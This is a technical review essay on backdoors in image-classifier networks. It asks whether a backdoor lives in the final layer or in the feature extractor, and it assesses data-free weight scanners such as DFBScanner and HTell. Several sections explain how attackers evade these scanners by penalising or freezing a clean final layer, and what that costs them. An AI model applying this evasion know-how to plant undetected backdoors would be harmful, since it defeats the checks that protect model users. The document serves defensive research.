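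*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* defines a model's backdoor region as all the features that the classifier labels as the target. By that definition, a clean network also has the region, and a backdoor only adds a new way to reach it. The paper also reports that, in poisoned models, multiplying the final-layer weights by the average feature shift gives a large positive number for the target class and small numbers for the others. This product depends on the shift as well as the weights, so a clean final layer can produce the same pattern. For example, in an ideal ten-class network with symmetric clean weights, a shift along the target's weight vector raises the target's logit nine times as much as it lowers any other.

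### How training moves the features

The gradient argument for a mark followed the final layer's half of each training step. The other half goes to the extractor. For a picture with label y, cross-entropy falls fastest when the features move in the direction

w_y − Σ_j p_j w_j

This points towards the label's weight vector and away from the average of all the class vectors, weighted by the network's current probabilities. If a network has already learned the clean classes and is then trained on a triggered picture of class A labelled T, it gives A a probability close to 1. The direction is therefore almost exactly w_T − w_A, which is (−3, 0, 3, 0), the shift in the third row of the table. Training thus pushes the extractor towards features that the clean weights already assign to T.

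The fourth entry of this direction is zero. Training on poisoned pictures doesn't push the extractor to use the fourth feature while every class gives it no weight, and doesn't push the classes to give it weight while the feature stays at zero. A dedicated trigger feature can therefore develop only if the feature or one of its weights is nonzero at the start. This is usually the case in real networks, since their weights begin at random values and a sticker will activate some existing features by accident. Each poisoned picture then changes both the extractor and the final layer during training.

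However, the extractor can't change the features of just one picture, because its weights also process clean pictures. Training on clean pictures counteracts any change that makes an ordinary A picture resemble T. If the trigger already produces a distinctive feature, a new weight in the final layer is the easier solution because it hardly affects clean pictures.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) found signs that the feature extractor contributes to the backdoor in a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. In a low-dimensional summary of the pixels, triggered pictures of one class were indistinguishable from clean ones, but their features clustered near the average for the target class. Such a summary can hide a separate direction for the trigger, and the comparison doesn't rule out that the final layer changed too.

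### What final-layer weights can prove

Statistics of the final layer have a more basic limit, because many different sets of weights can produce the same function. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output. A feature that comes out of a ReLU can therefore be any positive multiple c of its original size, provided the earlier weights scale with it. If every class's weight for that feature is smaller by the same factor, the logits stay the same:

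(w_ik / c) · (c f_k(x)) = w_ik f_k(x)

The factor can differ from feature to feature. The mean weight of class i is then (1/n) Σ_k w_ik / c_k, which depends on these arbitrary factors as well as on what the network does. The table compares the clean three-class network with three variants, none of which has a backdoor.

| Variant of the clean network | Predictions | Mean weights of A, B, T | Lengths of A, B, T |
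|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0, 0, 0 | 2.4, 2.4, 2.4 |
| (0, 0, 3, 0) added to every class vector | Same probabilities | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 3.0, 3.0, 5.2 |
| All class vectors doubled | Same labels, higher confidence | 0, 0, 0 | 4.9, 4.9, 4.9 |
| Third feature halved, its weights doubled | Same probabilities | −0.25, −0.25, 0.5 | 3.0, 3.0, 4.2 |

In the last variant, T's mean is far above the other two, and Dixon's Q is 1, its maximum. The average-weight test would flag T as a clear outlier, even though the network gives every picture the same probabilities as the original.

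The other two changes don't affect Q, which stays the same when all the class means are shifted or scaled together. But the added vector makes T's weight vector the longest, so length can also reflect differences that have no effect on the predictions.

Rescaling also affects HTell, because its uniform probes give every feature the same range, regardless of that feature's range on real pictures. In the last variant, T has the highest logit on two thirds of these probes, up from one third in the original, although both assign the same label to every picture.

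Weight statistics alone therefore can't prove that a network has a backdoor or that it lacks one. They become evidence when combined with knowledge of how training usually sets the weights. Training starts from random values in a standard range, and many recipes penalise squared weights, which favours a particular balance between a feature's size and the final-layer weights that use it. If the weights that produce a feature have a combined length of 1 and the final-layer weights that use it have a combined length of 4, the penalty is 1 + 16 = 17. Doubling the feature and halving the final-layer weights would lower it to 4 + 4 = 8. So networks trained with the same recipe, like most in DFBScanner's benchmark, tend to have comparable weights.

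### Networks with an untrained final layer

Research on saving memory suggests that a network can learn to classify pictures almost entirely by training its extractor. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) tested whether image networks need a trained final layer. They filled the layer with random class weight vectors of length one, all at right angles to one another, and kept these fixed throughout training. They trained the rest of the network as usual, along with the biases and a single number that scaled all the logits. They also rescaled each picture's features to length one. The table compares these networks' accuracy on pictures held back from training with the originally reported results for networks with a trained final layer.

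| Network | Dataset | Trained final layer | Fixed final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 93.03% | 93.14% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 77.73% | 77.67% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 65.9% | 65.4% |

In ShuffleNet, the final layer held more than half of all the network's parameters, and leaving it untrained cost half a percentage point.

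Hoffer and colleagues also proposed using a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are at right angles to one another. The matrix can be generated from a formula, so its weights don't depend on the training data, and an auditor who scanned them would learn nothing about what the network had learned. The average-weight test could also give a meaningless alarm. In the standard construction, the first row is all ones and every other row sums to zero. If the classes use complete rows, including the first, Q equals 1 and the test flags the first class whether or not the network has a backdoor.

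Later research on neural collapse suggests why a fixed layer can work. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reported that the classes' average features and their weight vectors converge on the same symmetric arrangement, apart from scale. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) defines this arrangement as one where the cosine between any two vectors is −1/(C − 1) for C classes, which is the widest equal separation possible. The clean weights in the three-class example have this form, with cosines of −1/2. If the average features for A, B and T are (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0), subtracting their mean, (1, 1, 1, 0), from each gives exactly the three weight vectors.

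If training tends towards this arrangement anyway, the final layer can start there. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) did this with a ResNet-18 that had only as many features as classes. Memory use fell by more than 20 percent, with no loss of accuracy on new pictures. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, kept the arrangement symmetric but rotated it at each step to the orientation nearest the current features, to speed up training. With either method, all the class vectors have the same length and the same average cosine distance from the others, so those two DFBScanner statistics could not identify the target class, whatever the training data contained.

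These results make it plausible that an extractor could also learn a backdoor with a fixed final layer. An extractor that can sort pictures into 1,000 classes for a layer of random weights should also be able to send pictures with a trigger to one of those classes. But Hoffer and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary pictures, where members of a class have a lot in common. A backdoor requires the network to classify pictures as T when they look like A except for the trigger.

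The fixed layer also led to considerably higher training error on CIFAR-10, even though accuracy on new pictures was the same. Hoffer and colleagues suspect that some training examples became harder to fit because the network could no longer make their features larger. Poisoned pictures might be among them. But this difficulty would come from rescaling the features to length one, which an attacker who keeps a clean final layer fixed doesn't have to do. The attacker's final-layer weights also already suit the extractor at the start, while Hoffer and colleagues' were random.

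Fixed layers did worse on a language task. Hoffer and colleagues trained a network to predict the next word and measured its perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. Perplexity was 74.1 when all weights were trainable and 81.2 with fixed word vectors from an earlier model. Random fixed vectors gave poor results. The team suggests that words are harder to separate in this way because many are closely related.

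Gu, Javidi and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data while keeping the weights of its symmetric final layer fixed, and the backdoor still worked, with 91 percent attack success. Practically the whole backdoor must have been in the extractor. Their method for removing backdoors replaces the final layer with a new random symmetric one, freezes it, and retrains the other layers on clean pictures. With 5 percent of the training data, this cut attack success to 2.6 percent in that network, and from 95 to 2.9 percent in an ordinary backdoored PreActResNet-18. The method's success on the ordinary network therefore doesn't show that the backdoor was in the final layer.

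### A common mark and a necessary one

The scanners' designers can accept all of this and still expect their methods to work on most backdoors, because ordinary training leaves the final layer free to change. That layer would end up exactly as it would have without the poison only if all the changes that poisoned pictures make to its weights cancelled out.

The extractor can produce most of the backdoor's effect while the final layer still shows signs of it. In Gu, Javidi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the features within each class were about as tightly clustered in backdoored networks as in clean ones, and the networks always chose the class with the nearest average features. Since the target class included the triggered training pictures, the extractor had probably moved their features close to those of real target pictures. Yet the target class's weight vector was shorter than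 the others. On German traffic signs, the features merged less closely. The researchers' measure of spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, rose from 0.16 in the clean network to 5.1 with 20 percent poisoning.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that every backdoor marks the final layer. How many backdoors do so must be measured, and it depends on which attacks and networks an auditor meets. DFBScanner's 97 percent and HTell's 99 percent come from benchmarks in which the attacks were free to change the final layer. Even there, DFBScanner detected only 66 percent of the backdoors in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues suggest that such a network needs "broader feature-space adjustments" to learn a backdoor, and that its two fully connected layers dilute the mark.

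The mix of attacks matters most for networks that pass the scan. Suppose 1 percent of networks contain a backdoor and DFBScanner performs as it did on the full benchmark. About 3 in 10,000 of the networks that pass would then be backdoored. If half of the backdoored networks instead had a final layer taken unchanged from a clean model, DFBScanner would flag that half only as often as it flags clean networks. About 52 in 10,000 of the networks that pass would then be backdoored, roughly half the 1 percent rate before the scan.

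## Experiments on where in the network a backdoor sits

Under the margin condition, a backdoor can sit in the final layer, the feature extractor, or both, so experiments have to show where backdoors usually end up. Some experiments check the final layer for a trace, which shows that the attack changed that layer. Others retrain or replace a layer and test whether the trigger still works, which shows whether the backdoor depends on that layer. The two kinds of experiment can give different answers for the same network. For example, if the extractor gives triggered pictures the features of target pictures and training has also raised the target's bias, a scanner could find the raised bias even though the backdoor would work without it.

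### Backdoors edited into stored weights

The clearest cases of a backdoor in the final layer come from attackers who edit a finished network. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker changes individual bits of the stored weights and tries to change as few as possible. In the DFBScanner paper, Yu and colleagues explain that the final layer is usually the best place to edit for this reason, and that most existing bit-flip attacks modify that layer.

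The three-class network shows why so few changes are enough. Raising T's fourth weight from 0 to 5 created a working backdoor without affecting clean pictures. If the network stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, flipping a single bit can change a weight from 0 to 64. An edit in an early layer would usually alter the features of clean pictures too, so the attacker would need further edits to repair the damage. But the single edit to T's weight works only because the extractor already has a feature that the trigger can activate.

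Yu and colleagues tested two bit-flip attacks on 8-bit versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They also tested DFBA, a data-free attack that edits a backdoor into a network within milliseconds, on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The table combines results from their two papers. BARBIE examines the later part of the network, not only the final layer.

| Detector | Bit-flipped networks found | Clean networks flagged | DFBA networks found | Clean networks flagged |
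|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-weight test | 24 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 33 of 64 | 2 of 64 |
| DFBScanner | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 64 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| HTell | 39 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 64 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| BARBIE | 40 of 40 | 3 of 20 | 64 of 64 | 29 of 64 |

The bit-flip results support scanning the final layer, but they are weak evidence of where backdoors end up when nobody chooses the location, because here the attackers chose it. The results also help explain the average-weight test's 16 misses. DFBScanner found all 16 by reading the same layer, so the test missed them because the mean is the wrong statistic for detecting a few large changes, not because the backdoor was elsewhere.

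DFBA is a better test of location because it edits weights along a path from the input layer to the output layer, so each backdoor has parts throughout the network. DFBScanner still found every DFBA backdoor from the last layer alone, including those in the 32 VGG-16 networks, where the average-weight test found only one. HTell also found all 32, but its random features pass through VGG-16's whole last block, so its result couldn't show that the last layer itself had changed.

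### Retraining from an early or a late layer

When an attacker retrains a network instead of editing it, the backdoor's location depends partly on which layers are free to change. In two speech-recognition networks poisoned with TrojanNN, Fields and colleagues found that the target's mean weight rose by almost twice as much when the attack retrained the network from the first fully connected layer as when it started earlier, from the fourth convolutional layer.

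Training left a smaller trace of the backdoor in the final layer when more layers were free to change, and the size of the difference favours the view that the extractor can hold part of the backdoor. But the target's mean was a clear outlier in both networks, which supports the scanners' designers. The comparison covers only two networks, and their triggers may have differed in strength because TrojanNN builds a trigger to suit the neurons it uses. The experiment also can't show how much of the trace remains in networks poisoned from the start of training, where all the layers are free to change.

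The two face-recognition networks are slight further evidence that the final layer reveals a backdoor. The TrojanNN attack is designed to work through a small set of neurons in the middle of the network, but the target's average still stood out. The two networks had almost identical patterns of averages despite their different triggers. Fields and colleagues attribute this partly to the attack's use of an already trained network, so the two are hardly independent examples.

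### Retraining the final layer on clean pictures

A defender can test whether a backdoor needs the final layer by retraining only that layer on clean pictures. Min, Qin and colleagues did this with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023). They used four attacks: a patch, a faint blended image, a nearly invisible pattern that differs in each picture, and a clean-label attack called label-consistent.

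When the attacker had poisoned at least 10 percent of the training data (5 percent for the label-consistent attack), retraining the final layer cut attack success to below 5 percent and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The extractor was unchanged, so the backdoor must have depended on the final-layer weights. The method failed at lower poisoning rates. The table shows averages over the four attacks at rates of 1 and 0.5 percent, for this method and three other ways of retraining on clean images.

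| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Retrain only the final layer | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Retrain all layers | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Replace the final layer with random weights, then retrain all layers | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Replace the final layer with random weights, freeze it, and retrain the extractor | 91.8% | 15.1% |

Min and colleagues plotted the features of two networks with the blended trigger. The triggered pictures formed their own cluster at a 10 percent poisoning rate, but were mixed in with clean pictures of the target class at 1 percent. In the three-class network, the separate cluster corresponds to triggered features of (3, 0, 0, 2), which the clean weights assign to A. The mixed case corresponds to (0, 0, 3, 0), which any final layer that recognises T will also assign to T.

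The backdoor might also have survived at low rates because training on clean pictures left the backdoored weights in place, though one finding counts against this. In the three-class network, clean pictures never activate the fourth feature, so cross-entropy steps on them would never change its weights. This would protect a backdoor best when the triggered features are most distinct, but Min and colleagues found the reverse.

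The networks with a new final layer are harder to explain that way. The new layer started with random weights, which held no trace of the attack, and all later training used clean pictures. The trigger still worked on about half the pictures on average, and on 96 percent of them for the label-consistent attack at 0.5 percent poison. The backdoor must therefore have survived in the extractor, which supports the sceptics of final-layer scanning.

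The last row of the table suggests that the final layer still helped keep the backdoor in place. When Min and colleagues froze the original final layer and retrained the extractor, the features changed too little to remove the backdoor. With a frozen random layer, the extractor had to rearrange the features of every class, and the triggered pictures separated from the target class. This method was less effective against the label-consistent attack at 1 percent poison, which still succeeded 65 percent of the time.

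Min and colleagues finally proposed Feature Shift Tuning, which retrains all layers with a new final layer and adds a penalty when that layer resembles the old one. The penalty is the inner product of the new and old weights, and a constraint keeps the overall length of the weights the same. This forces the features to change without freezing the final layer. Min and colleagues report that the method removes backdoors more consistently than the simpler methods while maintaining clean accuracy.

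Yu and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the training data in their main benchmarks, a rate at which Min and colleagues found that the backdoor depended on the final layer. A benchmark with less poisoned data could be harder for scanners.

Yu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in a smaller experiment, with 48 patch-backdoored ResNets at each rate. HTell found all 48 at 10 percent poison, 46 at 5 percent and 43 at 1 percent. The average-weight test found 43, 40 and 32. Both found the fewest backdoors at the lowest rate, which fits the idea that more of the backdoor sits in the extractor when the rate is low. But HTell still found about 90 percent of the backdoors at 1 percent poison, so the final layer can evidently keep a trace even at rates where retraining it doesn't remove the backdoor. However, the two teams trained their networks differently, and Yu and colleagues did not test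 0.5 percent.

### New heads on backdoored extractors

Some attackers never modify the classification head. BadEncoder and DRUPE put a backdoor into a feature extractor trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. When customers train their own heads on that extractor, the resulting classifiers can inherit the backdoor. Both attacks make the features of triggered pictures resemble those of clean ones.

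In the HTell paper, Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 extractors on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a common self-supervised method. They then trained heads, each a small fully connected network with two hidden layers, on house numbers and traffic signs. The test set had 120 classifiers with backdoored extractors and 60 clean ones.

| Detector | Backdoored classifiers found | Clean classifiers flagged |
|---|---|---|
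| Average-weight test | 3 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| HTell | 119 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| BARBIE | 108 of 120 | 6 of 60 |

These backdoors came from the extractor, which was the only part the attacker changed, and they still worked with heads trained for another task. This strongly supports the claim that an extractor alone can carry a backdoor. It also makes HTell's result puzzling, because HTell feeds random features into the head, so the extractor can affect the response only through what the head learned from it.

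Yu and colleagues say that the attacks can still cause an abnormal decision boundary for the target class, but they don't explain how this happens when the head is trained separately. The attack may also distort the features of clean pictures. Training the head on those features would then carry the distortion into its weights.

In the three-class network, suppose the attack gives triggered pictures and clean T pictures similar features by changing both. Clean T pictures then produce (0, 0, 3, 2) instead of (0, 0, 3, 0), while A and B pictures stay the same. A new final layer starts with all its weights at zero and takes one training step of size 1 on a clean picture of each class. The results are:

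- A: (2, −1, −1, −0.67)
- B: (−1, 2, −1, −0.67)
- T: (−1, −1, 2, 1.33)

This training used no triggered pictures, but T is the only class with a positive fourth weight. With uniform probes, T would have the highest logit 64 percent of the time, compared with a third without the distortion. With Gaussian probes, the figure would be only 35 percent. HTell used Gaussian probes for these classifiers, so the distortion would have to be larger than in the example, or the hidden layers would have to amplify it.

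The hidden layers may also explain why the average-weight test failed. The test covers only the last of the head's three layers of weights, so it would miss an abnormality in the first two, while HTell's probes pass through all three. DFBScanner covers the same layer as the average-weight test, but Yu and colleagues did not include it in this comparison. The experiment therefore shows that probing a whole head can reveal a backdoored extractor, but not that a static scan of the final layer could.

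Yu and colleagues give the number of classifiers but not the number of separate extractors beneath them. Heads trained on the same extractor share its peculiarities, so 30 successful tests of such heads could provide little more evidence than one. The classifiers used to set the thresholds may also have shared extractors with those in the test.

Luck is still unlikely to explain the result if HTell also had to identify the correct target class. If there was only one backdoored extractor for each combination of attack and task, and each favoured a class at random, the chance that all four would favour the right class is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/43 × 1/43, or about one in 185,000. Uneven class sizes don't explain the result either, because none of the 60 clean heads trained for the same tasks exceeded the threshold. The effect is probably real in these extractors, but the experiment can't show how often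 it would occur in others.

### Swapping layers between networks

Copying layers between a clean network and a backdoored one is a more direct way to locate the backdoor. The three-class network illustrates how the result of copying would depend on where the backdoor sits.

| How the backdoor works | Clean final layer in the backdoored network | Backdoored final layer in the clean network |
|---|---|---|
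| The extractor already responds to the trigger, and the attack changes only a final-layer weight | Backdoor fails | Backdoor works |
| The attack creates both a trigger feature and a weight for it | Backdoor fails | Backdoor fails |
| The extractor gives triggered pictures target features, and the final layer is unchanged | Backdoor works | Backdoor fails |

A backdoor that fails when a clean final layer replaces the old one may therefore still depend on the extractor, so the second column alone can't distinguish the first two cases. Similarly, the retraining results at high poisoning rates establish that the backdoor needed the final layer, but the extractor may have been just as necessary.

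Research on federated learning, in which participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results, has swapped layers throughout the network. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) uses a clean model and a backdoored one with the same structure. It first puts one clean layer at a time into the backdoored model and measures how much attack success falls. It then copies the layers with the largest effects into the clean model to test whether they transfer the backdoor. The paper calls layers that do so "backdoor-critical".

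This procedure can identify single layers that have learned the backdoor, or combinations of layers that have learned it together. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) repeats the approach and reports that moving the critical layers into a clean model raises its attack success to about that of the backdoored model.

The swaps show that part of a network can be enough to transfer a backdoor. They don't show by themselves whether backdoors sit at the end of the network or earlier, because the critical layers could be in either place. Layers can also carry a backdoor jointly, which counts against any simple choice between the two locations. A final-layer scanner might detect one part of such a backdoor, but a defender who repaired only that part could leave an extractor that still responds to the trigger.

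The results also depend on how the models were trained. In the 2026 study, the attacker first trains a clean model until it stops improving and then continues training it on poisoned data. The poisoned model therefore starts from the clean model's weights, and layers swapped between the two still fit together. Layers from two independently trained networks usually wouldn't, since the same feature might be in position 3 in one and position 300 in the other. But poisoning a finished network may change fewer layers than poisoning it from the start of training, which is what most attacks in the DFBScanner and HTell benchmarks did. The backdoors in those benchmarks may therefore not be concentrated to the same degree.

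### Different triggers for the same backdoor

A backdoor may respond to patterns that the attacker never used. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that training on one trigger creates a route to the target class that other changes to the picture can also activate. If so, teaching the network to ignore the original trigger may leave that route intact.

The researchers first checked that their estimate of the feature shift, δ, described the original backdoor. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures along the average direction of the shift. The target class's average probability was about 7 percent with no movement, about 90 percent at 60 percent of the full distance, and nearly 100 percent at the full distance.

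The experiment shifted the features at the input to the final layer, so only that layer took part in the rest of the calculation. This confirms that the shift and the final-layer weights together are enough to produce the target label, but it does not show which of them the attack had changed. If the extractor shifts features towards those of real target pictures, a clean final layer would give much the same curve. Applying the same shift at the input to the final layer of a clean network whose features match the backdoored network's would help to tell the two cases apart.

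Next, the researchers computed small changes to each picture that would produce the target label and move the features in the direction of the shift. They allowed each pixel to change by up to an eighth of its range. Across 24 combinations of dataset, network and backdoor, these alternative triggers succeeded on 63 to 100 percent of pictures.

BAN and NAD, two methods for removing backdoors by further training, cut the original triggers' success on CIFAR-10 to between 8 and 21 percent, but new alternative triggers still succeeded on 63 to 87 percent of pictures. The paper suggests that the target's weight vector kept a large component along the shift after this training. That would place the surviving part of the backdoor in the final layer, but the evidence is the triggers' success, not a measurement of the repaired weights.

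The alternative triggers may not depend on the backdoor. Networks without backdoors are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small, computed changes that cause a chosen error. The researchers checked that the original triggers had no effect on clean networks, but they did not report searching for alternative triggers on those networks. A standard search that ignored the feature shift also reached the target for 97 to 99 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures with three of the four backdoors, even when each pixel could change by only 1/32 of its range.

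Alternative triggers also differ from an ordinary trigger because the researchers computed a new one for each picture. Their success doesn't require a general rule in the network, so it is weaker evidence of one than a sticker that works on every stop sign. The triggers aligned more closely with the feature shift when the researchers searched explicitly for that alignment, but this shows only that the search worked.

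When the researchers computed changes that could cause any error, the target was among the least common wrong labels in backdoored ResNet-18s. They conclude that the target's region is not close to most clean pictures, which complicates the claim that a backdoor enlarges that region. This is compatible with HTell's results, because random features can lie far from those of real pictures, and a region can be large there without being near the clean classes. HTell's success therefore doesn't show that clean pictures lie close to the backdoor. Running the same searches on clean networks, trained in the same way and aimed at the same class, would show how much of the alternative triggers' success comes from the backdoor.

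## What it costs to keep the final layer clean

Most of the backdoors in the scanners' benchmarks come from attackers who made no attempt to hide from a scan of the final layer. An attacker who knows how the scanner works should be able to train the network to pass it, because the feature extractor can in principle carry the whole backdoor. The scanners' designers reply that a network trained this way will classify normal pictures less accurately or its trigger will fail more often.

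The papers on the average-weight test, DFBScanner and HTell each measure what an attacker loses by evading the paper's own method. In the evasions they consider, the attacker either penalises the final layer during training for looking unusual or keeps a clean model's final layer fixed.

### The 2021 test

Fields and colleagues tried only the penalty, training sets of ten backdoored traffic-sign networks at different penalty strengths. As the penalty grew, the target class's mean weight moved back among the means of the other classes, which removed the outlier that the average-weight test looks for. Average clean accuracy fell from 0.976 to 0.958, and attack success from 0.991 to 0.983.

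Neither loss is likely to be due to chance. Clean accuracy varied little between networks trained in the same way (the standard deviation was 0.003 without the penalty and 0.005 with it), so the difference between the two averages is about ten times its standard error. The difference in attack success is about five times its standard error. But the loss of attack success would hardly matter to an attacker, since the trigger failed on 1.7 percent of pictures instead of 0.9 percent. The loss of accuracy is more serious, because errors on normal pictures rose from 2.4 to 4.2 percent.

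The penalty also created a new irregularity. In Fields and colleagues' other traffic-sign networks, with or without a backdoor, each class's weights were spread fairly symmetrically, with many close to zero. In the penalised networks, many of the target class's weights had moved to nearly the same small negative value, which offset the higher average of the rest. The team saw this only in the target class of penalised networks and describe it as easy to detect by eye.

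A scanner could check for this pattern, but an informed attacker could then try to avoid it. The irregularity is therefore a weakness of one penalty rather than a general obstacle to evasion. A final layer taken unchanged from a clean network would not have this irregularity.

### How far detection fell in 2026

Yu and colleagues tested both kinds of evasion against DFBScanner and HTell. The table compares the share of backdoored networks each scanner detected in these tests with its detection rate on its full benchmark.

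| Scanner and dataset | Ordinary backdoors | Final layer penalised | Final layer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner, CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 65.0% | 11.7% |
| DFBScanner, traffic signs | 98.4% | 56.7% | 2.5% |
| HTell, CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 53.6% | 10.7% |
| HTell, traffic signs | 99.3% | 38.6% | 5.0% |

HTell did better than DFBScanner on ordinary backdoors but worse on penalised ones. One possible reason is that DFBScanner uses many statistics, so a penalty that hides the backdoor in some of them may leave it detectable in others, whereas HTell uses only one number per class.

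DFBScanner probably detected none of the backdoors in networks with a fixed final layer, because its result for each backdoored network must match its result for the clean network that supplied the layer. It flagged 11.7 percent of the backdoored networks and 6.1 percent of the clean CIFAR-10 networks, a difference that could easily be chance with so few networks. The alarms on backdoored networks are therefore better understood as false alarms, although Yu and colleagues write that DFBScanner can still detect some of these backdoors.

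This explanation is weaker if a detection counted only when the scan also identified the right target class. False alarms would then account for only about one of the 14 detections on CIFAR-10, and the final layer may not have been completely fixed in every network.

HTell flagged 15 of 140 CIFAR-10 networks with a fixed head, but only 4 of 147 clean networks in its main benchmark. If the fixed heads were really unchanged, the two rates should be about the same. The difference could arise if several of the 140 networks shared one clean head that happened to look suspicious, but Yu and colleagues don't say how many clean heads they used.

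Some weight scanners have not been tested against an informed attacker. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters, which are small sets of extra weights used to fine-tune a language model, but leaves informed attackers to future work. DFBScanner's drop from 98.4 to 2.5 percent on traffic signs is a reason not to rely much on such a perfect score.

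### Two papers with opposite answers

The two papers by Yu and colleagues disagree about what the attacker gives up. The next table shows the reported changes in percentage points.

| Paper and dataset | Penalised: clean accuracy | Penalised: attack success | Fixed: clean accuracy | Fixed: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | −2.74 | −2.73 | −9.38 |
| DFBScanner, traffic signs | −1.24 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −7.92 |
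| HTell, CIFAR-10 | −1.36 | −2.16 | −0.19 | +0.49 |
| HTell, traffic signs | −1.24 | −2.57 | −0.88 | +0.52 |

The DFBScanner and HTell papers agree to within 0.6 points on every measure for the penalty, but differ by more than eight points on attack success for the fixed layer. The DFBScanner paper concludes that fixing the layer disadvantages the attacker more than penalising it does, while the HTell paper concludes the opposite.

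Either result is plausible. Confining the backdoor to the extractor could make it less reliable, because its layers also have to process clean pictures. But a penalty interferes with weights that the network also needs for clean pictures, whereas a clean model's final layer already classifies those pictures well.

The known differences between the experiments don't explain the conflict. The HTell paper used seven architectures, ten attacks and two random target classes, which gives 140 networks for each dataset and kind of evasion. The DFBScanner paper doesn't list the architectures or attacks for this test, and it gives the number of networks as 240 in total in one place and 240 for each kind of evasion in another. Only the second count fits the results, because 2.5 percent of 120 networks is three, while 2.5 percent of 60 is one and a half.

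A count of 120 would fit DFBScanner's main benchmark, which has six architectures and ten attacks, with two targets each. The main difference in architecture would then be SqueezeNet, which appears only in the HTell benchmark, but it can't account for the gap. If the other six architectures lost 9.38 points of attack success on CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet would have had to gain about 60 points to bring the average change up to +0.49. Yu and colleagues report high attack success for ordinary backdoors in both papers, so a gain that large wasn't possible.

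The attacks probably overlap too, since HTell's list includes at least nine of the ten in DFBScanner's main benchmark. Training length doesn't explain the conflict any better. For CIFAR-10, the standard setting was 100 passes through the data in the DFBScanner paper and 50 in the HTell paper, but both used 50 for traffic signs, where the conflict is nearly as large.

Neither paper states the baseline for the changes, so those in clean accuracy could be relative to clean networks or to ordinary backdoored ones. But a difference in baselines would normally affect the penalised networks too, and the two papers agree on those. The discrepancy more likely comes from how the team trained or scored the networks with a fixed layer, which the papers don't describe in enough detail to compare.

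The averages may also hide large differences between attacks. If one attack in ten stopped working completely and the other nine were unaffected, average attack success would fall by more than nine points, about as much as the DFBScanner paper reports for CIFAR-10. An attacker could then use one of the other nine with no loss of success. If every attack lost nine points instead, an attacker using these methods could not avoid the loss. The papers don't report results for each attack or any measure of spread, so it is impossible to tell which happened.

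EboYu's repository for DFBScanner describes programs for choosing statistics and running the scanner, but it lists no releases, so an outsider who wanted to check the costs would probably have to train the networks again.

An earlier experiment gave a result between these two answers. Gu, Javidi and colleagues tested a backdoored network with a fixed symmetric final layer, and its attack success rate was about four points lower than that of their ordinary backdoored network. But they compared only two networks, and the fixed layer did not come from a trained clean model.

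Even if the higher estimate is right, the attacker still has a useful backdoor. Most ordinary backdoors in the DFBScanner benchmark worked more than 90 percent of the time, so a loss of eight or nine points would typically leave attack success above 80 percent.

### When more of the network has to stay clean

*FreeEagle* (2023) reports a much larger loss for the attacker. The paper presents a data-free detector that examines the later part of a network, starting from a layer the auditor chooses, and tests it against an attacker who confines the backdoor to earlier layers. In a 22-layer GoogLeNet trained on traffic signs, attack success fell to about 5 percent when the backdoor was confined to the first ten layers. The detector still flagged 44 percent of these networks, with a false positive rate of 2 percent. The paper concludes that an attacker can evade the detector only by giving up attack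 success.

They also tested an attacker who altered the network's output probabilities to make them look less suspicious. Detection fell only slightly, from 99 to 93 percent on traffic signs and from 88 to 82 percent on CIFAR-10.

The 5 percent figure doesn't apply to final-layer scanners. FreeEagle's attacker had to keep more than half of the network free of the backdoor, whereas an attacker evading DFBScanner only needs the last layer to look clean. FreeEagle's developers found that attack success dropped rapidly as they confined the backdoor to fewer layers. This suggests that the loss of attack success depends on how much of the network the auditor inspects, and that it could be small when only the final layer must look clean.

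### Whether an auditor would notice the lost accuracy

Fields and colleagues argue that lower clean accuracy may reveal tampering when an auditor knows what accuracy to expect from a given architecture and dataset. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the drop in attack success, and so can't use it as a sign of tampering.

The auditor needs labelled test pictures to notice a loss of clean accuracy, but data-free scanners are designed for auditors who have none. A customer might discover the loss on real pictures, but only after the network is in service.

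Whether an auditor can detect a loss of accuracy also depends on the number of test pictures. On CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000, the measured accuracy of a network that is right 94 percent of the time has a standard error of about 0.24 points. An auditor who knew the expected accuracy would easily notice a loss of 2.73 points but could not distinguish a loss of 0.19 points from sampling error. With only 500 pictures, the measurement could easily be off by two points in either direction, which is more than the penalty reduced accuracy in either 2026 paper.

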